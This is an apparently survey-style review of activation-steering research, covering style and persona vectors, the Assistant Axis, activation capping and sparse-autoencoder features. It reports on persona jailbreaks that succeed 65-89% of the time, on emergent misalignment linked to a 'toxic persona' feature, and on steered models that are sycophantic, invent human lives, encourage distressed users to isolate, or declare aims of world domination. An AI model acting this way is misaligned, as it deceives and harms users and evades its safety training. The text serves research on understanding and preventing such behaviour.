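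People compared some of these outputs with those of TinyStyler, a small model trained for this task. They preferred steering in 114 of 210 judgments and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 chose steering in 71% of Reddit comparisons, and people chose it in 62%. The human study used only the shortest texts and didn't include prompting, so the claim that steering captures an author's style better than a good prompt is still supported only by automatic scores.

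The aspect vectors also share a large component, which Tran and colleagues interpret as the core of the author's style. They acknowledge that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites, which is much the same problem as with the GPT-3.5 answers. This could matter a lot, because the shared component alone scored 0.267 on StyleCAV on development data, compared with 0.378 for the merged vector.

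Other recent methods organise the vectors differently. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) gives each author coordinates in one shared style space, and *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) separates a user's stable habits from those that depend on context.

### Style axes found by sampling

All of these methods require choosing the style in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked for styles without choosing them first. They sampled 30 answers to a single prompt, averaged each answer's activations at the second-to-last layer, and used PCA to find the two directions along which the answers varied most. The topic stays roughly constant because every answer responds to the same prompt.

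They then steered the model both ways along each axis and used Llama 3 8B to label the difference in one word. For a message celebrating a project launch, steering one way along an axis produced the opening "Hey Team!" and steering the other way produced "Greetings esteemed colleagues". The label for this axis was "Formality".

Eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axis names matched one of these requests. The two axes covered 43.6% of what each person had asked for, and the most that two axes could cover was about 52%. When Mallavarapu and Gu applied PCA to embeddings of the texts instead of the model's activations, 38.4% of the names matched, and the axes mostly captured length and vocabulary.

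The 72.8% match rate is probably inflated. Eight people made about four requests each, so a name had about 31 chances to match, and it counted as a match if its embedding was similar enough. In a single run, 62.5% of names matched by this standard but only 25% matched exactly. "Formality" would suit many of the 20 prompts, so it would be useful to know how well a fixed guess would do, or a list of relevant styles requested from the model.

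The ratings of the outputs are stronger evidence. The same eight people rated how well the texts from the two ends of each axis matched its name, and 75.6% of their 320 ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This supports the claim that moving along these directions changes style in a way people can recognise, but not that it gives fine control over style. In preliminary tests, vectors from contrastive pairs steered more strongly.

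How well the method works also depends on the model. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the names matched, because the answers varied more in format and structure than in style.

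## Directions for character traits and persona

A character trait should affect what a model does as well as how it writes. A sycophantic model agrees with users who are wrong, whether its tone is gushing or dry. A steering vector for sycophancy might make the model agree with mistaken users more often, or it might only add compliments. An automatic judge could give both outputs the same score.

### From a written description to a vector

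Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for trait vectors in *Persona Vectors*. Their method starts from the name of a trait and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe the steps:

1. A capable language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
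2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half are for testing.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scores answers for the trait from 0 to 100.
4. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then compute the mean difference between answers with the trait and answers without it.
5. They compare layers and keep the vector that steers best.

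Because the answers are ordinary text, this method avoids the problem Panickssery and colleagues had with answer letters. But the vector also captures anything else the system prompts change about an answer, including its vocabulary.

The trait description can make this worse. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, described altruism as "Responses that emphasize benefiting other people", but a model can emphasise other people's benefit and still keep all the money. They also used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the training answers and to rate the steered ones, so a vector for words that this judge associates with altruism would get high ratings.

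### How far the scores move

Lambert describes how a model's responses change as researchers steer it more strongly towards "evil". At a strength of 0.5, its advice becomes slightly less ethical. At 1.5, it recommends manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme, harmful content with apparent enthusiasm.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using the Big Five, psychology's standard dimensions of personality. They computed one vector for each end of each dimension. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's scores for five of the ten vectors.

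| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Careless | 1 | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The model was already so dependable that the score could rise only slightly. Self-interest barely increased either, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Carelessness rose sharply, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose with it, from 25.3% to 29.1%. The vector for "inventive" raised that share to 29.8%, while "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%.

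To check the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, three human experts rated 200 of the answers without knowing the steering strength. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.91 on average. This is good evidence that the judge rates answers much as people do. It doesn't show whether the ratings reflect the trait or only its vocabulary, because people rating a short answer may also be responding to the vocabulary.

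In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extended the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if its unsteered score is at least 70 and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. They call it steerable if its score starts below 70 and rises by at least 10 points. A trait is intractable if its score starts below 70 and barely rises, or if the method can't produce a usable vector.

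All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly brings out behaviour that departs from what training encouraged. This pattern is partly a result of the scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5 points.

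The method also requires the model to produce answers that show the trait. When the system prompt asked gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused, so there were no evil answers to average. Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector from a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the model. Adding that vector to the original model produced the trait, though some refusals remained in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Failing to extract a vector therefore isn't evidence that the model lacks a direction for the trait.

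### What steered models do with money

Economic games can measure a trait such as altruism without a rating of how altruistic a text sounds. Sun and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B play several, including the dictator game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The model stated its decision with a brief justification, and GPT-4.1-mini only extracted the amount.

The model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 with the altruism vector at a strength of 3. It also offered more in two other games about dividing money and cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. So the vector changed the model's decisions as well as its descriptions of them.

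The vector also changed the model's vocabulary. In the dictator game, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at a strength of 3. At −3, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer, up from 0.2 without steering. It is unclear from these results whether the vector changed the decision directly, or made the model write about kindness and then choose an amount to match. Asking the model for only the amount, with no justification, would help distinguish the two.

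Ratings and decisions sometimes changed by very different amounts. In one game, the model had cost the other player $100 and could pay compensation. Between strengths of 0 and 5, the altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

In a trust game, a model could invest money with a player who had kept everything last time. As the strength of a forgiveness vector increased, a judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model invested less. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and to mention the possible gains. Steering also made the model's choices less forgiving in games about punishing a player and choosing a partner.

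The amount invested is an imperfect measure of forgiveness, since even a forgiving person might restore trust in small steps. But anyone who used this vector to make an agent more cooperative would have made it less so, and the judge's scores would not have shown this.

Steering away from altruism worked poorly. Offers fell slightly as the steering strength went from 0 to −2, then rose again in two of the games at more negative strengths. Chen and colleagues had also found that steering towards a trait usually works better than steering away from it. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations. Alternatively, the model may already have been fairly selfish, since it gave $15 without steering. At large strengths in either direction, the answers also became less coherent, and some switched between English and Chinese.

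One result suggests that these vectors do more than add words. Sun and Zhang computed a second vector for expecting other people to be altruistic, and asked the model to predict how much the other player would give. This vector changed the predictions more than the original altruism vector did. If both vectors only added talk of generosity, they should have had similar effects. The evidence is limited, because the training texts for the two vectors also differed in wording and all the results come from one small model.

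### Adding and subtracting traits

If traits are directions, researchers should be able to build a personality by adding several vectors:

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

Here each v is a trait's vector and each α is its strength. To test this, Feng and colleagues turned each item of the BFI-44, a standard personality questionnaire, into a scenario and had GPT-4.1-mini score the model's response from 1 to 5. This is better than asking the model to describe itself, since self-reports often disagree with a model's behaviour, but the scores still come from a judge reading text.

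Scaling a single vector raised scores almost linearly with strength for nine of the ten vectors, all except "dependable". Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Lambert reports that adding "inventive" and "outgoing" raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

Feng and colleagues subtracted "solitary" from "outgoing" and found that extraversion rose. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.84 and so point in nearly opposite directions. If they are equally long, subtracting "solitary" is almost the same as doubling the strength of "outgoing", since the result is 1.92 times as long as "outgoing" and points only 16 degrees away from it.

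One experiment kept the "outgoing" vector at a strength of 1 while varying the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. At the best layer, the agreeableness score rose from 85 to 98, while the extraversion score rose only from 84 to 86. So the model could become more or less compassionate while staying about equally outgoing. Other pairs of traits may be harder to control independently. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless", for example, are positively correlated, perhaps because the two traits often appear together in text.

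Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at a strength of 2.5. Some pairs of steerable traits collapsed, meaning that both scores fell more than 20 points below the scores from using each vector alone. No pair that included a natural trait collapsed. Some traits may conflict, but some of the collapses may also come from steering too strongly, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either one. Repeating the test with the sum scaled back to the original length would show how many collapses are due to excess strength.

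Steering may also have little advantage over a good prompt. On PersonalityBench, a separate test, Feng and colleagues added the scores for the two ends of each dimension, for a maximum of 10. With Llama 3 8B, steering averaged 9.60, fine-tuning 9.61, and prompts with model-written trait descriptions 9.43. A prompt with a single adjective got 8.39, but this figure is doubtful because the paper gives that prompt 7.18 for neuroticism in one table and two scores that add up to 9.54 in another.

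Feng and colleagues also built a system that chooses new steering strengths before each reply, and report that it barely affected general knowledge. On the MMLU exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% without the system and 70% with it. But the system chose strengths near zero for these questions, so the scores are weak evidence about how much steering itself harms general knowledge.

### Anticipating and limiting changes in training

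Persona vectors can also serve as probes. Chen and colleagues projected the activation at the last prompt token onto a trait's vector. According to Lambert, this projection predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait, so a developer could flag a problem before the model writes anything. The prediction is much easier if some of the prompts openly ask for the trait, because the projection may then reflect only the instruction. It is harder to predict which of two ordinary questions will get a more sycophantic answer.

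The same vectors can help screen fine-tuning data, which can change a model's personality by accident. Chen and colleagues compare the projection of each training answer on a trait vector with that of the model's own answer. If a training answer has a projection of 5 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer has 2, the difference of 3 suggests that the example would make the model more sycophantic. Lambert notes that this can catch examples that text-based filters would miss.

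Developers who want to keep such data can use preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during training. Suppose a model's projection on the sycophancy vector is normally 1, and matching the training answers requires a projection of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the projection reached about 4. If the developers add 3 throughout training, the projection is already 4, so there is little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. When they remove the vector after training, the projection returns to about 1.

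Chen and Arditi recommended this method in a follow-up because it preserved scores on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked for other side effects. They fine-tuned three models on answers that were either sycophantic or hallucinated (containing invented facts), at steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, training raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained at a strength of 3, and how often the models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

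| Model | Sycophancy at strength 3 | Hallucination at strength 3 | Harmful compliance at 0 | Harmful compliance at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Preventative steering only partly prevented the traits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) got better results with the method at a strength of 5 than at 1, so a strength of 3 may have been too weak. The method did little harm to general ability, as MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths.

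The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than it affected hallucination, possibly because answers without invented facts often decline the question by saying that the model has no information. The vector would then partly represent answering rather than declining. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers weakened refusal and that steering counteracted this. Under either explanation, the vector represents more than hallucination.

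For sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B's harmful compliance stayed at 48% on one safety test, HarmBench, but rose from 42% to 59% on another, XSTest. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### A map of 275 roles

Each of these vectors represents one trait, but a persona combines many. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main ways whole personas differ and for the helpful assistant's place among them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

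The researchers chose 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and used Claude to help write five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers into those that fully adopted the role and those in which the model still called itself an AI, and discarded the rest. Averaging the activations within each group gave up to two vectors per role, and between 377 and 463 per model.

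Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector from each role's vector and applied PCA. Centring suited this analysis because they were studying how roles differ, though it can hide what a set of contrastive pairs has in common. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance.

The roles' positions on the first component were similar across all three models, with correlations above 0.92. In Llama, the component runs from ghost, hermit and wraith to tutor, reviewer and consultant. Lu and colleagues then added the models' normal answers, given without a role. These lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range on the first component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine.

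This suggested that the main difference between personas is how much they resemble the default assistant. Lu and colleagues defined a direction for it directly:

Assistant Axis = (average activation in normal answers) − (average of the vectors for fully adopted roles)

In the middle layers, the mean difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component, so the two directions were at most about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance, but their definitions don't guarantee that they are interchangeable. Lu and colleagues recommend the mean difference because the first component might represent something else in another model.

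Bards and consultants also write very differently, so the axis could partly represent theatrical as opposed to businesslike prose. This is more plausible because the components were nearly identical when Gemma's base model, the version before assistant training, processed the same answers. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the axes come from the original training on general text. But the base model was processing text that the finished model had written in character, and might have separated it by style alone.

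Steering the base models gives better evidence that the direction already had a meaning before post-training. Lu and colleagues gave the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B openings such as "My job is to" and steered them towards the assistant. The models then described therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. Such directions take some training to appear. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors could not be built from some early checkpoints because the output was incoherent or didn't express the persona.

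### Steering towards and away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested steering away from the assistant using 50 roles close to it, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually played these roles while still calling themselves AI systems. With some steering, Qwen, in the role of an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, while Gemma more often took on non-human identities and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. So the far end of the axis doesn't correspond to a single persona, and steering that seems to change a model's identity at moderate strengths mostly changes its style at high ones.

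The effects of steering towards the assistant are harder to explain by vocabulary. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks assigned the model a persona likely to help with harmful requests. Without steering, they succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, while the same questions without a persona got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

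Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, with only a slight increase in refusals in some models. When a prompt told Llama to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. The steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators, so steering changed the advice itself and not just its tone. In 91.6% of 200 answers, the judge agreed with a human on whether the content was harmful, which is a clearer question than how altruistic a text sounds.

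### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean a model's movement away from the assistant persona during a conversation. They had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Projections on the Assistant Axis stayed close to normal during coding and writing tasks, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models tested, whichever model played the user.

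Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the projection high. It fell when users demanded that the model reflect on its own nature, described their emotional troubles, or asked for writing in a particular voice. The drop for writing in a particular voice suggests that the projection partly measures style, since a model can write a rough, ironic passage on request without changing its character.

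Where an answer fell on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on a slow build-up over the conversation. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer moved from the previous one. A conversation may still drift over many turns because each answer influences what the user writes next.

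To test whether a low projection goes with bad behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question. The lower the projection of the first answer, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But distance from that end did not predict harm well on its own, since the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from it and the demon was more harmful. The role prompt was also still in the conversation for the second question, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer.

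### Activation capping

An intervention gives stronger evidence than these correlations. Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping, which leaves an activation alone unless its projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a limit τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1. Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. For h = (1, 4), the projection is 1, which is 2 below τ, so the formula adds 2 along v and gives (3, 4). For h = (5, 4), the projection is 5, which is above τ, so h doesn't change.

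They set the limit at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which was close to the average for normal answers. Those answers lie near one end of the axis, so they presumably counted the percentile from that end. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each model.

This reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Overall performance didn't fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But if 65% to 89% of the attacks succeeded without steering, 26% to 35% would still succeed after a 60% cut. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and limit using results from these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

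They then replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, Qwen told a user who believed they were awakening an AI, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded more cautiously and didn't encourage the belief. In others, uncapped models encouraged distressed users to withdraw from everyone else, while capped models suggested talking to other people. The users' messages stayed the same in each replay, so these examples don't show how a real conversation would have continued after the better answers.

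Capping therefore changed the substance of the models' advice, in situations where a change in vocabulary alone would matter little. It is less clear that capping worked by restoring a persona. The normal answers used to compute the axis are also harmless, so the axis may contain a general direction for avoiding harm. Comparing these results with those from capping along a refusal direction would show how much the persona adds.

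## Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

For all of the persona directions so far, researchers chose the traits or roles in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a large sample of ordinary text instead. It is a small network that learns to break the activations at one layer of a language model into many reusable parts, called features. Researchers then work out what each feature represents and can steer with any that look useful.

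### How an SAE takes an activation apart

If models store concepts in superposition, an activation is a fixed offset plus a few active concepts from a very large set, each with its own direction. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its first layer, the encoder, computes an activation value for every feature:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

Here h is the model's activation, wᵢ is the direction in which the encoder looks for feature i, cᵢ is a learned number called a bias, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The second layer, the decoder, uses these values to rebuild the activation:

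ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's decoder direction, and b is the offset. Every feature also has an encoder direction, which is used for reading, while the decoder direction is used for writing. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) compares the encoder to a detector and treats the decoder direction as the feature itself. Park and colleagues' theory of the last layer also has separate directions for probing and steering.

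Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + z₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error of the activation, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because the SAE could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by halving every z and doubling every d.

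Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also pushes that feature's strength slightly below 5. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5, because reducing the strength from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 of squared error but removes 0.5 of penalty.

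Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

### Naming the features

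Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the labels by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 texts per feature matched the feature's label. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included mentions of other bridges and tourist attractions.

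These ratings show whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second harder to measure. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages and found that the same feature had the highest average activation in all of them.

Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features with the tags people had already given Stack Exchange posts. If a feature is active throughout most posts tagged "baseball" and few others, it gets the label "baseball". This method doesn't rely on a language model's guess, but it can only find concepts that have a tag.

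Some features look relevant to persona. In a blog post also called *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Willison quotes Templeton and colleagues on features for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise, and an empathetic "yeah, me too". Finding these features did not require writing sycophantic and neutral answers to compare. But such labels describe only when a feature is active, not how turning it up changes the model's output.

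### Clamping is a form of addition

Researchers turn a feature up or down by clamping it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value a. They could replace the model's activation with the SAE's altered reconstruction, but that would also discard everything the SAE failed to rebuild. Templeton and colleagues therefore kept the error, and Jørgensen and Hansen write out the steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction ĥ and the error e = h − ĥ.
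2. Replace the feature's value z_f with a. Only one term of the sum changes, so the new reconstruction is ĥ + (a − z_f) d_f.
3. Add the error back: h′ = ĥ + (a − z_f) d_f + e.

Since ĥ + e is the original activation, this simplifies to

h′ = h + (a − z_f) d_f

Clamping therefore adds the decoder direction much as ordinary steering adds a steering vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature already was. If z_f is 2 and the researcher clamps it at 10, clamping adds 8 d_f.

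| Value before | Clamping at 10 adds | Fixed steering at strength 10 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 d_f | 10 d_f |
| 2 | 8 d_f | 10 d_f |
| 13 | −3 d_f | 10 d_f |

Because features are sparse, most tokens are in the first row, where the two methods are identical. They differ mainly on text already about the concept, where clamping can weaken a feature that was stronger than the target.

Clamping at zero resembles ablation, but it removes only the amount that the SAE attributes to this feature. Ablation removes everything along d_f, including the contributions of other features that point partly the same way.

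Many researchers add a fixed vector instead of clamping the feature. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the feature's decoder direction by its highest activation in training and by a steering strength. Researchers can compute this vector in advance, so the SAE doesn't have to run while the model generates text. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, also adds the decoder direction in its main results. Its appendix tests a variant that clamps a feature only when its value is below the target, which prevents the weakening shown in the last row of the table.

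### What SAE steering inherited

SAEs came from research on superposition and from older methods for finding sparse codes in data. Turner and colleagues' paper on Activation Addition, Zou and colleagues' paper on representation engineering, and the first prominent papers on SAEs for language models all appeared between August and October 2023, so the dates don't support calling steering vectors and representation engineering precursors of SAEs. Persona Vectors appeared in 2025, a year after SAE steering in Claude.

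The claim is more accurate for steering with SAE features than for SAEs themselves. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) say that earlier work on steering vectors, including that of Turner and colleagues, guided how they turned SAE features into interventions. Radford and colleagues did something similar even earlier, in 2017, when they in effect clamped the sentiment neuron.

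SAE steering shares the main assumption of steering vectors, that concepts are linear. The decoder can only add up directions, so it has no single feature for something like the circle of weekdays. SAE steering also makes the same additive edit as steering vectors, and researchers still have to find the edit's strength by trial. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports clamping features at 3, 5 or 10 times their highest natural activation, while Wang and colleagues measure strength relative to the typical size of the model's activations.

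In either unit, a push's effective strength can vary within one conversation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), activations in a Qwen model had an average length of 1,577 in the prompt and about 840 in the answer. A push of length 1,000 was about 63% of the average length in the prompt and 119% in the answer. The push made the activations in the answer 57% longer.

SAEs mainly change where the directions come from. An SAE doesn't need contrasting texts, so it avoids the confounds those texts introduce. But a feature can still combine things that often occur together in ordinary text, and the researcher now has to find the right feature among millions and trust its label.

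### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its highest natural activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Claude then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model became widely known as Golden Gate Claude. A feature that tracks a landmark changed the character the model presented, which suggests that labels are not a reliable way to sort features into topics and personas.

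A feature for errors in code is more informative. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and on division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. When the researchers clamped it at three times its maximum in a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they clamped it at minus five times its maximum in a program with a bug, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

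The paper calls its steering results compelling evidence that the labels match how the model uses the features. The results are good evidence that the features can control the model's behavior, but weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily uses them, because a feature never reaches 10 times its maximum on its own and the ReLU keeps it from being negative. Clamping the error feature at zero while Claude reads faulty code would test more directly whether Claude relies on that feature.

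### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used an SAE to look for the cause.

Their SAE had 2.1 million features. It had no sparsity penalty like Anthropic's and simply kept the 64 largest activations for each token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then searched for relevant features in four steps:

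1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that can bring out bad behaviour, and calculate how much each feature's average activation rose.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rose most and steer the original model with each at the same strength.
3. For the 40 with the strongest effects, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and keep the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
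4. Keep the 10 features that controlled misalignment best, and interpret them.

Feature #10, named for having the tenth-largest rise in activation, was the strongest. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and jailbreaks, especially jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Its peak activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

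Adding the feature's decoder direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. When asked, the steered model said it would wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

Even without steering, the feature's activation rose in every misaligned model from the bad-advice and insecure-code experiments, and the size of the rise perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

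Another experiment suggests why training would strengthen this feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with it and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on all the sets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. A model trained to give bad advice can therefore get better at predicting that advice just by activating the feature, even if that makes it worse in other ways.

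Together these results are much stronger evidence than steering alone, because they connect the feature to what training changed. However, subtracting a multiple of the direction can push an activation well past the point where the feature is absent, so it could suppress bad answers in some way other than removing the feature. The researchers also used the same 44 questions to choose the features and to report their effects, which probably makes the effects look somewhat larger than they are. As a partial check, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature still came 58th out of 2.1 million.

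This feature does not explain all of the models' behavior. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, although the models had been trained on wrong advice. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Several of the ten strongest features concern sarcasm, and others concern understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. These sound more like styles than intentions. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than those trained on subtly bad advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the first group. The models may therefore seem malicious partly because they have learned to write mock advice.

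Researchers can also find such a direction without an SAE. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues, who used a mean difference to find a vector for general misalignment, then ablated it to make misaligned models behave better. For Wang and colleagues, the SAE's advantage was speed, because it gave them a list of candidate directions to test.

### The same search in four open models

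In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. This cancels out features that become more active in any model trained on medical questions, which the comparison with the original GPT-4o did not guarantee.

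They took the 200 features with the largest differences in each subject and picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or similar behavior. The table shows how many of these features produced misaligned answers when added to a well-behaved model, and the highest rate of misaligned answers reached while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The last column gives the range of misaligned-answer rates after fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice.

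| Model | Features tried | Features that worked | Best rate with steering | Rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, activates on attempts to put a model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's feature. With it turned up, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. In Gemma 2, the three best features each led to a different kind of answer to the same prompt: a declaration of world domination, rules for how men and women should behave, and a call for mass mobilisation.

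To check whether steering with any feature would produce these effects, Vetter and colleagues tried 50 random features per model from the same lists of 200. In the three models for which they give averages, the best rate was between 0.06% and 0.20% for random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the selected ones. The labels are useful for choosing features, but four out of five features with a promising label didn't work. How much a feature's activation had risen didn't correlate with the effect of steering.

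The tests on misaligned models show more about whether a model uses a direction. If misaligned behaviour depended on the features that best produce it, subtracting them should remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that produced the most misalignment failed to restore good behaviour across subjects, but subtracting a different feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind that model's misalignment, so a feature can evidently produce a behaviour in one model without being responsible for it in another.

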